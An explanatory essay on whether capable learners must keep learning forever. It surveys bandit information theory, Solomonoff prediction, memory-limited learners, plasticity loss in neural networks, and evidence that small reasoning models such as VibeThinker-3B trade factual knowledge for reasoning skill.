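Suppose a chess program of fixed strength prints a string of letters before each game. Each string repeats the previous one and adds a letter picked at random from A, B, C and D, so every letter an observer has not seen adds 2 bits of uncertainty. After 10 strings, the observer's uncertainty is 4 bits for string 12 and 20 bits for string 20. The strings are novel because later ones are harder to predict. After 15 strings, the uncertainty about string 20 has fallen to 10 bits. The strings are learnable because seeing more of them makes a given later string easier to predict. The program meets both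 conditions forever, even though its chess never improves.

Hughes and colleagues could answer that the observer chooses the loss, and so decides which features of an artifact matter. A sensible observer of a chess program would ignore the letters. But then the observer must supply a standard of usefulness that the definition does not contain.

Zhu and Van Roy build that standard in. They study bandits, a simple class of problems named after slot machines. An agent picks an action, receives a reward that usually includes some random noise, and picks again. Its actions never alter the problem, so only its knowledge changes from one step to the next. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn ρ on average:

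B_ρ = inf { I(θ; A) : E[r̄_θ(A)] ≥ ρ }

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and r̄_θ(A) is the average reward of that action given those facts. The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the action depends on the facts, and it is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever the facts were. The symbol "inf" means the lowest value of I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action that earn at least ρ.

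In the earlier choice between a safe option worth 100 and a risky one worth 120 or 60, an average reward of 100 has a bit-equivalent of zero. An average of 104 requires about 0.2 bits, and the maximum of 110 requires 1 bit, which is enough to identify the risky option's payoff. The value of information is the reverse measure, the reward that a given piece of information adds.

To decide whether an environment is open-ended, Zhu and Van Roy take the expected reward ρ_t at each step and average the bit-equivalents over the first T steps:

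B̄_T = (1/T) · (B_ρ₁ + B_ρ₂ + … + B_ρ_T)

The environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Over a long run, an agent that takes ten times as many steps must then reach rewards that require at least roughly ten times as much information. The test needs no observer. It applies to the environment, so whether a capable agent must keep learning depends on the environment it is in.

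### Why a finite menu is never open-ended

With 8 possible actions, it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to name one. Those 3 bits are enough to identify the best action, however much else there is to learn about the environment, so no attainable reward can have a bit-equivalent above 3. For any finite set of actions, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. An average that cannot exceed a fixed maximum cannot grow in proportion to T.

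Zhu and Van Roy illustrate how much total information can exceed useful information. Suppose each action has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which the agent observes without noise. A single observation has infinitely many digits and so contains infinite information, but nearly all of it is useless for choosing an action.

Having infinitely many actions doesn't make an environment open-ended either. Suppose the average rewards of the actions are independent draws from one distribution, so that trying one action reveals nothing about the others. After T steps the agent has tried at most T actions, and identifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits. That limit is about 10 bits after a thousand steps and 20 after a million, which is far too slow a rate of growth to qualify. Zhu and Van Roy also rule out standard models in which reward varies smoothly over a limited range of actions, as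 a cake's quality might vary with oven temperature and baking time. The unknown pattern in these models has infinitely many components, but the finer ones matter so little that their total influence is finite.

These theorems apply only to bandits, which present the same choice every time. A doctor choosing among 8 drugs for 1,000 kinds of patient may need up to 3 bits of information for each kind, or 3,000 in all, and more if new diseases keep appearing. Zhu and Van Roy name this restriction as a limitation, and want to extend the definition to environments that change or that respond to what the agent does.

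The measure also does not count computation. By this measure, a program that has the rules of Go already has all the information about the game. AlphaGo worked out consequences of those rules through self-play, but the bit-equivalent does not count that work. The same is true of much of mathematics, where the axioms are known and the difficulty is in deriving results from them.

### The insatiable bandit

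Zhu and Van Roy show that open-ended environments exist by constructing one, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It has infinitely many features, each with a fixed value that the agent doesn't know at the start. The values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. At each step, the agent switches on any finite number of features, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise.

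An agent that switches on an unexamined feature therefore loses 1 on average. But about 16% of features have a positive value, averaging about 0.53. An agent that knows a feature's value exactly can leave it off unless it helps, and so expects to gain 0.16 × 0.53, or about 0.083. Without noise, an agent that tries out a feature loses 1 on average and then gains an average of 0.083 at every later step, so the gains make up for that loss after 12 steps. Knowing 12 features is worth about 1 per step and knowing 1,200 is worth about 100, and there are always more to examine.

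Earning reward in this environment always requires information. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent with I nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which switches on n features on average, can expect a reward of at most −n + √(2nI). With 8 nats, an agent can expect at most 3 if it switches on one feature, 4 if it switches on four, and 3 if it switches on nine. The highest value of this bound is always I/2, so each unit of reward requires at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Simply checking whether each feature is positive uses about 7.6 bits per unit of reward.

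Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, fails here. The agent draws a random guess at every unknown value from its current beliefs, then acts as if the guesses were true. With infinitely many unexamined features, infinitely many guesses are positive by chance, so the agent tries to switch on all of those features. Limiting it to a large finite set doesn't help. Among 1,000 unexamined features, it would switch on about 159, for an expected loss of 159, and the loss grows with the size of the set.

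The cautious alternative is to consider only the first M features. Such an agent has 2^M possible actions, so it can never use more than M bits. With M = 100, its reward levels off at about 8.3 per step. The agent comes to understand those 100 features as well as it needs to, but it ignores all the others.

Zhu and Van Roy's own algorithm, truncated Thompson sampling, also uses only the first features but widens this window over time. It runs in epochs, each twice as long as the one before and, once the window starts to grow, covering about twice as many features. Within an epoch, it runs ordinary Thompson sampling on those features. The window must grow fast enough to keep bringing in new features, but slowly enough that the agent has time to learn them. With such a schedule, the reward per step and the average bit-equivalent both grow roughly in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy also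 prove that no agent can achieve faster growth.

They describe the algorithm as a sanity check and warn that it may be fragile in practice, because a designer must set the schedule in advance. The constants in their proof are extremely conservative and allow only about one feature for every 18,000 steps of an epoch. The agent also needs an ever-growing list of features to switch on, which a learner with limited memory could not store.

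The example applies to the real world only to the extent that the two are similar. The insatiable bandit always has more features to discover, and the millionth is worth as much as the first. If later discoveries mattered less and less, so that their total influence was finite, the environment would be closer to the smooth models that Zhu and Van Roy rule out.

### Endless learning for a bounded reward

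Rewards in the insatiable bandit can grow without limit, which might seem to be what makes it open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy show that it isn't. In a variant they call the insatiable logistic bandit, the features work as before, but the agent's reward is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum of the values it has switched on. The reward gets closer and closer to 1 as x increases and never reaches it. The variant is still open-ended, because each further step toward 1 requires more information. Their lower bound, converted to bits, is

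B_ρ ≥ 2 log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2

| Average reward | Gain over the row above | Information required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | – | 4.6 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 11.3 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 17.9 bits |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 24.6 bits |

Each row adds 6.6 bits to the minimum but a tenth as much reward as the row before. In Zhu and Van Roy's proof, which assumes no noise, the agent tries one new feature per step and keeps those that turn out positive. The proof's bound implies that the agent's expected reward is above 0.98 after 100 steps and within about a trillionth of the maximum after 500.

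An endless need for information therefore does not guarantee endless gains. Strictly, the agent's understanding is never sufficient, since another feature could always improve its reward. But everything it could still learn after step 500 would add no more than about a trillionth of a unit to its reward at any one step. The model includes no penalty for thinking or memory. If learning reduced reward by even a billionth of a unit per step, an agent that kept learning forever would average less reward than one that stopped after 500 steps.

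## A learner smaller than the world it studies

Zhu and Van Roy's agent can keep improving only because its list of features can keep growing. People, animals and machines, however, all have finite memories. Before asking how they should use them, it helps to know how much a predictor with no limits could learn.

### What an unlimited predictor has to learn

Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. It reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each possible next digit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the sequence. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so the predictor favors short programs without excluding long ones. It drops every program whose output conflicts with the digits so far. The probability it gives a next digit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting that digit.

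The digits may depend partly on chance. Call the true probabilities μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states Solomonoff's bound on the predictor's total error:

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ)

Here ξₜ is the probability the predictor gives to a 1 at step t, μₜ is the true probability, and the sum runs over every step of an infinite sequence. If the shortest description is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. The expected squared error therefore exceeds 0.01 at fewer than 34,700 steps, which need not come at the beginning.

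The bound holds because the true description is one of the predictor's hypotheses, with a starting weight of about 2^(−1000), so the predictor gives every sequence at least about 2^(−1000) times the probability that the true process gives it. Its total loss over all time is therefore at most about 693 (1,000 × ln 2) more than that of someone who knew the true probabilities. The expected squared error at each step is at most half the expected excess loss at that step, so the total expected squared error is at most about 347.

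Hutter also gives a limit on the number of wrong guesses. If the environment involves no chance, the predictor makes at most about 693 in this example, plus a constant. If it does involve chance, even someone who knew the true probabilities would keep guessing wrong, and the predictor's extra mistakes grow only with the square root of that person's total. After that person's first 10,000 mistakes, the predictor would have made at most about 4,400 more than they had. After a million, it would have made at most about 38,000 more, or under 4%.

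A finite amount of learning is therefore enough in any world with a finite description, even one that never repeats itself. The digits of pi go on forever, but a short program generates them all. The bound places no limit on learning in the insatiable bandit, whose infinitely many independent values have no finite description. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because that would require determining whether each program will ever produce another digit.

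### General predictors cannot be simple

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that no predictor a computer can run is both simple and very general. In this proof, a predictor has learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes from some point on.

For any predictor, we can build a sequence by writing, at every step, the opposite of what it predicts, so that it gets every digit wrong. A program that writes this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor, for example, must fail on some sequence that can be described in little more than 500 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits is enough, or about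 1,021 bits plus a constant for n = 1,000.

The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It gives some support to the view that intelligence needs ever-growing knowledge, because a designer needs ever longer programs to cover ever more complex worlds, and no program covers them all. But the result concerns only what the predictor contains before it sees any data, and it requires the predictor to succeed on every sequence up to the given complexity, including those constructed to defeat it.

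A simple predictor can do very well in a complex world if the world has the right kind of regularity. Legg points out that a short program can learn any repeating string, even one that repeats the same block of a million random digits. The program's code stays short, but it has to hold those digits in memory while it runs.

### Learning with three memory states

Most real learners have too little memory. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that is part of the world it studies and so must be smaller than that world. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules them out one by one. An agent inside its world may be unable to store even one accurate description of it, so it has to reason in some other way.

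In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) worked out what a learner with very little memory should do. The world stays in one of N possible states. In each round the learner guesses the state, without finding out whether it was right, and then receives a signal. All it can remember is which of M memory states it is in. A signal can move it to another memory state, and its guess depends only on its current one. It aims to be right as often as possible in the long run. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually be right every time.

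Suppose someone draws balls from a bag, putting each one back, and must guess whether the bag is mostly red or mostly blue. Three quarters of the balls have the bag's main color. If the person's memory has only two states, the best strategy is to remember the color of the last ball, which gives the right answer 75% of the time.

A learner with three memory states can use one for red, one for blue and one for undecided. From the undecided state, they move to the state matching the next ball they draw. In the red state, drawing a blue ball moves them back to undecided only with a small probability δ, and the blue state works the same way. If three quarters of the balls are red, the chance of leaving the red state on any draw is δ/4, and the chance of returning to it from undecided is 3/4. For the blue state, these chances are 3δ/4 and 1/4. In the long run, moves into and out of each state must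 balance, so the learner spends 3/δ times as long in the red state as undecided, and 1/(3δ) times as long in the blue state. They therefore spend nine times as long in the red state as in the blue. As δ shrinks, the time spent undecided approaches zero and the success rate approaches 90%. A fourth memory state, used in the same way, would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%.

If δ were zero, the first ball would decide their guess forever, and they would be right only 75% of the time. A learner with so little memory does best if it never quite stops learning, even though the world doesn't change and the learner's memory doesn't grow. A learner that could count a hundred draws could then stop learning, settle on an answer, and almost certainly be right.

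### When it pays to ignore a possibility

With three possible bags, red, blue and green, and three memory states, the person has a choice. They can remember the last ball and guess its color. Or they can never guess green, and use all three memory states to tell red from blue. Leung's formulas give these success rates if the three bags are equally likely:

| How strongly a ball favors its own bag | Guess the last color | Never guess green |
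|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 to 1 | 71% | 64% |

When the evidence is weak, the person does better by ignoring green. At 2 to 1, they are then right 80% of the time if the bag is red or blue, and never if it is green. At 5 to 1, a single ball is informative enough that considering all three colors works better.

Leung proves a more general version for equally likely states, when there are as many memory states as states of the world and that number is even. Among policies that treat all considered states alike, the best one ignores some states whenever signals are weaker than a threshold of about 2.7 to 1 with four states and 6.7 to 1 with eight. In less symmetrical cases, the learner should ignore states that are improbable, matter little, or are hard to tell apart from another state. Leung compares this with overconfidence. Someone fairly sure of their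 own ability may do best to treat every team failure as evidence about their teammates.

None of this is necessary if memory is large relative to the number of possible states. Leung's construction assigns a row of memory states to each state of the world. The learner moves forward along a row when signals favor that state and, less readily, back when they favor another. The learner's shortfall compared with the Bayesian shrinks exponentially as M/N grows. More memory always helps in this model, but the gain soon becomes very small.

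What the learner stores also matters. Suppose it has 1,024 memory states, or 10 bits, and uses them to record its latest signals. It can remember the last ten signals if there are two kinds, but only the last two if there are 32 kinds. A running tally of the evidence for each possible state of the world needs no more memory when there are more kinds of signal.

Leung then lets the world and the memory grow together, with N increasing in proportion to M^h. If h is less than 1, the learner's errors shrink toward zero. With h = ½, for example, a learner with 10,000 memory states might face 100 possibilities and have 100 memory states for each, while one with a million might face 1,000 possibilities and have 1,000 memory states for each. If h is 1 or more, the learner eventually ignores almost every possibility, and its success rate falls toward zero when no small group of possibilities holds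 much of the probability.

Memory that grows only as fast as the number of alternatives is not enough, because with more alternatives it takes a longer run of evidence to make any one of them stand out, and a fixed number of memory states for each cannot record it. In bits, h = 1 means that the learner has roughly enough memory to name the true state and little more, while h = ½ means that it has about twice that. Zhu and Van Roy's bit-equivalent leaves out this extra memory for weighing evidence, because it counts only the information that an action depends on.

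Leung's threshold supports ever-growing memory only for a learner that faces ever more possibilities. The model also doesn't count the knowledge needed to design the rule for moving between memory states. The designer has to know how probable each signal is in each state of the world, so this learner, like Legg's predictors, depends on some knowledge being there before learning starts.

### Simple rules that predict better

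Ignoring information can also help when memory is plentiful but evidence is scarce. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews tests of three prediction methods on 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. A typical task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues such as writing scores. Multiple regression calculates the best weight for each cue. Tallying gives every cue the same weight and counts how many point to each school. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of past reliability and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two schools.

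The researchers fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the rest. Regression fitted the first half better than the two simple rules did, but both rules predicted the other half better. Take-the-best predicted best on average, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision while the other two methods used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

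Tallying tends to outperform regression when the cues together explain no more than about half the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer examples per cue, and the cues overlap in what they measure. Regression is then prone to overfitting because it has too few examples to estimate the cues' separate effects.

Gigerenzer and Brighton draw the stronger conclusion that more information can reduce accuracy even when it is free, and they cite Good among those who thought otherwise. But Good's theorem assumes an agent that revises its probabilities correctly, and regression on a few dozen examples does not do that. An ideal learner could use every cue and give the doubtful ones little weight.

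The simple rules also depend on knowledge that is easy to overlook. People chose sensible cues beforehand, and take-the-best needs past cases to rank them. When other psychologists tested take-the-best against neural networks and other flexible methods on a similar task, it did well but not noticeably better than they did. The evidence is good that a learner with few examples should use a simple rule, but it doesn't show that the learner would be better off without more examples.

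In another of Gigerenzer and Brighton's cases, data is not scarce. A baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. They have to keep watching the ball, but they can ignore its speed, its spin and the wind, and they never need to work out where it will land.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think that in most interesting problems, the learner is much smaller than its world. According to *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a summary of Javed's talk at the Canadian research institute Amii, the big world hypothesis holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way of acting even with infinite data. Javed argues that algorithms that work well when a network has more parameters than it needs can fail in a big world.

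An agent that can't store the whole solution can often do well by storing the part it needs now. Suppose a quantity alternates between 10 and 20, staying at each value for a hundred steps. An agent that can store only one number and can never change it does best with 15, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. A second agent also stores one number but replaces it with each new reading. It is wrong by 10 once every hundred steps, for an average squared error of 1. A third agent has room for both numbers and the schedule. Once it has learned them, it makes no errors and can stop learning.

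The second agent learns forever because it lacks the third agent's memory. It does well only because the quantity usually stays the same from one step to the next. If the quantity were set to 10 or 20 at random at every step, copying the latest reading would give an average squared error of 50, twice that of always predicting 15.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) places the big world hypothesis at one end of a scale and the platonic representation hypothesis at the other. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, argue that deep networks will keep converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. If so, there is a fixed structure to learn, and a large enough network could in principle finish learning it.

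The evidence for convergence is that large models develop similar internal representations. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* questions what people infer from this. Its author worries that people have taken too literally the idea that language mirrors reality, and doubts that language models learn models of the world.

Even if the convergence is real, it doesn't show that the models are complete. Road maps of a country drawn at the same scale agree closely, and they all leave out the same footpaths. Networks might likewise agree on the broad structure of the world while missing most of its detail. Both hypotheses could then be true, because a learner could finish learning the structure but still have to keep up with changing details.

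### Is an agent that stops learning always worse off?

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning favors the idea that learning has an end. As Abel and colleagues note, researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Every such process has at least one optimal fixed policy. But a small agent may be unable to represent that policy, which is a reason to treat learning as adaptation, as Abel and colleagues propose. They leave open how to measure an agent's progress when it has no solution to reach.

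Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation. They base their own definition partly on the work of Herbert Simon, who held that organisms do well enough to get by and do not generally optimize. They add a search for novelty that has no fixed objective, like the one by which evolution keeps producing new ways of living. Their account gives some support to both sides, because each organism needs only to be good enough to survive, while the process that produces organisms never finishes.

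In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues proved that a certain kind of agent is suboptimal if it stops learning. The agent is a small computation running inside a larger one, which is its world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. The grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could contain an agent.

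Part of the result holds whatever the agent's goal. A finite patch has a finite number of possible configurations, so the agent cannot produce some patterns of behavior. For example, an agent with ten internal states and no input cannot repeat a cycle of a thousand different actions. But this limit matters only if the agent's goal requires such behavior.

The claim about stopping depends on a particular goal, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behavior is complex but its past makes that behavior predictable:

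interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Here K is again the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior. No practical method can compute it in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor frozen at the present moment with one that keeps learning. The agent's score is how much learning reduces the squared error.

Suppose the frozen predictor expects 10, and the next five values are all 20. Its squared errors add up to 500. A predictor that copies the latest value is wrong only once, for a total of 100, so the agent scores the difference, 400. If the agent stops updating its predictor, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues call this zero trivial. An agent that already predicted everything perfectly would also score zero, because learning could not improve its predictions.

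This part of the proof therefore follows almost directly from the objective, which rewards learning itself. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake maker, which wants cheesecake and learns only to get it. The less trivial part of the proof covers the case where the predictor keeps learning but the agent's policy stays fixed. The agent's actions then become regular enough that the predictor eventually has nothing left to learn, which is a loss only for an agent that values having more to learn.

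In the proof, any change of internal state also counts as learning for the simplest agents. By that standard, merely remembering the last few minutes, as AdA does within a task, is learning. It is much easier to accept that a capable agent must keep remembering recent events than that it must keep acquiring new skills.

Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative, and their experiments do not test it. They suggest that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behavior that requires no more than that level, including behavior that earns ordinary rewards. If so, the objective would measure something that matters to agents with other goals.

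### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The experiments test whether neural networks can keep learning. The agent has no outside environment and observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It has to choose actions that a frozen predictor would get wrong but one that keeps learning can predict. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. Deep linear networks only multiply and add. ReLU networks, a common type, also set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent far more complicated functions.

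The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Making the linear network wider helped slightly and making it deeper helped a lot, although extra layers do not let a linear network represent anything a single layer could not. In this test, the network that could represent more was worse at continuing to learn. However, the task is artificial and has no goal outside the agent's own predictions.

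The collapse resembles a problem that Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had demonstrated on more ordinary tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained deep networks on long series of image-recognition problems drawn from the ImageNet collection, and on reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

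Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic by continually resetting a small share of their least-used units to random values. Lewandowski and colleagues later pointed to learning algorithms designed to preserve plasticity and to evidence that linear methods don't lose it. Their own results suggest that plasticity loss can appear even when nothing outside the agent changes, though they call the loss only "apparent".

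Jeen reports a related difficulty from tests of reinforcement learning on stored data. Models trained first on a small, poor dataset and then on a better one did no better after 250,000 steps than models trained on the better data from scratch. Earlier learning again gave the networks no advantage, though these tests do not isolate loss of plasticity.

Loss of plasticity is a serious practical obstacle to systems that learn forever. But it is a fault in particular training methods, so it provides little evidence about whether such systems would benefit from endless learning. An agent in a changing world could badly need new knowledge and still be unable to absorb it.

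### A full memory has to forget

Even with that fault fixed, a network could not keep storing more forever. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible contents, and once it is full, a learner can record something new only by discarding something old. Resetting little-used units is one way to choose what to discard. Leung's learner never uses memory on the least useful possibilities at all.

How much a learner loses by forgetting depends on whether it will need the forgotten information again. In the example with 10 and 20, the agent that overwrites its single number has an average squared error of 1 because it must relearn each value every time that value returns. More memory is worthwhile if the resources it uses matter less than that error. If the quantity moved to an unpredictable new value every hundred steps and never returned to an old one, a record of past values would be useless. The agent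 would have to keep learning forever, but it would only need to store one number.

A learner benefits from storing more and more knowledge only if new things keep appearing and old ones keep becoming useful again. A doctor who meets new diseases while the old ones persist needs to keep adding to what they know. A trader who needs only today's prices can discard yesterday's, however long they trade.

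## The proposal for a small model that reasons well and knows little

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, proposed a language model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. He calls it a "cognitive core". Such a reasoning core would store few facts and look up the rest, as a doctor consults reference books instead of memorizing every disease. If such a model could match much larger ones, a highly capable system would need to store only a modest amount of knowledge.

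Karpathy thinks that today's models rely too heavily on what they have memorized. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives a model facts, and it builds the internal procedures the model uses to pick up patterns and solve problems. Karpathy wants to keep the procedures and remove most of the facts, which he thinks are "probably holding back" the models when a task differs from anything on the internet. He ran into this while writing a small chatbot program. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step during training, but the AI coding tools he tried kept suggesting the standard one. People are much worse than models at memorizing, and Karpathy considers that an advantage because it forces them to learn general patterns.

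Some experimental evidence supports this diagnosis. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, gave six language models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items. Models do these tasks easily in Python. Each prompt contained the language's full rules and worked examples, but the models averaged only about 12% accuracy in one language and 29% in the other. In the harder language, GPT-4o printed the right word 13% of the time after seeing ten examples. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, did so 65% of the time, though it sorted only 1% of the lists correctly.

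These failures suggest that the models' skills depended on familiar languages. They don't show that stored facts caused the problem, since a model that had memorized less might have done just as badly. The better results of o1 also suggest that training in reasoning can help without removing any knowledge. Large models have since proved new mathematical results, such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, so a large memory evidently doesn't prevent original work, though it may still hinder it.

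### How a core would look things up

Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. Patel roughly estimates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage for each training token. When the same model reads text in its input, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, about 35 million times as much. A model therefore answers questions about a book much better when its input includes the relevant chapter.

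The small model would detect that it lacked the answer to a factual question, search for a suitable passage, add the passage to its input and reason from there. Han and colleagues propose a similar design, with a reasoning network and a separate memory that the network learns to read from and write to. The network would process only a short stretch of text at a time, which they hope would make it harder to learn coincidental patterns.

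Karpathy guesses that a core could be very good with about a billion parameters. He blames the size of current models on their training text, because a random page from the internet is mostly junk, and compressing so much of it takes "memory work instead of cognitive work". Better models could pick out the useful text and teach the core directly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Goedecke explains in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that distillation works so well because ordinary text shows a model only which token came next, while a large model can supply a probability for every token that might have.

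A core is attractive in practice because it could run on a phone. Goedecke points out that a model asked to find the most important email in an inbox normally uses all its parameters for every token, including those that store the order of the kings of England. Karpathy says that a core would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason on its own.

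### How many facts fit in a parameter

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on invented facts. A program makes up biographies, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and so on at random. Because the choices are random, no detail can be derived from another, and researchers can calculate how many bits it takes to record them all. The network's loss on the details then shows how many of those bits it has stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a later estimate of about 3.6.

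Reusing a network's layers does not raise this figure. A looped network passes its data through the same layers more than once, so it does more calculation without adding parameters. In tests using facts about up to 500,000 invented people, small looped networks and small ordinary ones both stored about 2 bits per parameter. In reasoning, however, the extra calculation could replace parameters for these networks. An ordinary network with three layers got 11% right when given arithmetic expressions with 24 operations to work out in one go. A network that ran its three layers four times got 92% right, while one with twelve separate layers got 35%.

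At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Li puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, since roughly 500 years are plausible. The model must also record which institution the year belongs to. If picking out one name from a billion takes another 30 bits, each fact needs 39 bits, and the model can hold about 154 million of them.

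That estimate is generous because it leaves no parameters for language or reasoning. The networks in the tests also saw each invented biography 1,000 times, while most facts on the internet appear much less often. According to another estimate that Li cites, a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. If capacity grows in proportion to size, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold about 0.3% of them.

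### A test made of obscure facts

Li's own study, first released in April 2026, measured how much real models know. It uses 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the year in which a university, museum or sports club was founded. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculating or applying a rule, so that the test would measure little besides stored facts.

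The scores follow model size closely. Li plotted the accuracy of 93 open models, whose sizes are public, against the logarithm of their parameter counts, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. A straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and the line puts a 3-billion-parameter model at about 32% and a trillion-parameter model at about 72%. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For these, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use, as one would expect if facts are spread through the whole network.

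Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. On tests of general capability, the model size needed for a given score has halved about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge improved at the same rate, scores on factual tests would rise by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods have evidently given models more skill per parameter, but not more knowledge of obscure facts.

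Part of the close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models, ranging in size from half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to set each question's level, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This filter favors questions on which larger models do better. It can't easily explain the lack of progress over time, because the larger models were mostly also the newer ones, so the filter should have helped newer models. A more serious problem is that Li's scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Some recent models decline to answer more often, which could hide a modest gain in knowledge.

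### VibeThinker-3B

The clearest example of reasoning ability without matching factual knowledge is a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model with only 3 billion parameters could reason about problems whose answers a computer can check. They took an existing model of that size, pretrained mainly on code, and fine-tuned it on detailed solutions by much stronger models. They kept several different solutions to each problem so that the model would learn more than one approach. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, with most weight on problems that the model solved about half the time. Finally, they trained it on its own best solutions and on following instructions.

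The table compares the result with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad-level mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
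| OJBench (harder competition programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

The model matched DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 200 times its size, on the first mathematics test and nearly matched it on LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues also had the model attempt 32 new programming problems, from contests held in April and May 2026, four times each. It succeeded in 123 of the 128 attempts, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Small networks have also done well on ARC puzzles, which test how efficiently a system works out an unfamiliar rule.

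The model was much weaker on GPQA-Diamond, and extra computation helped little there. In one setup, the model attempted each problem 32 times, listed five key claims from each attempt, checked them, and gave more weight to answers whose claims passed. This raised its score on a Harvard–MIT mathematics competition from 89.3 to 95.4, but its GPQA-Diamond score only from 70.2 to 72.9.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Checkable reasoning relies on a few reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, tracking constraints and correcting mistakes, so it compresses into a small core. Broad knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, and covering them takes parameters. The hypothesis fits Li's results and the tests of looped networks well.

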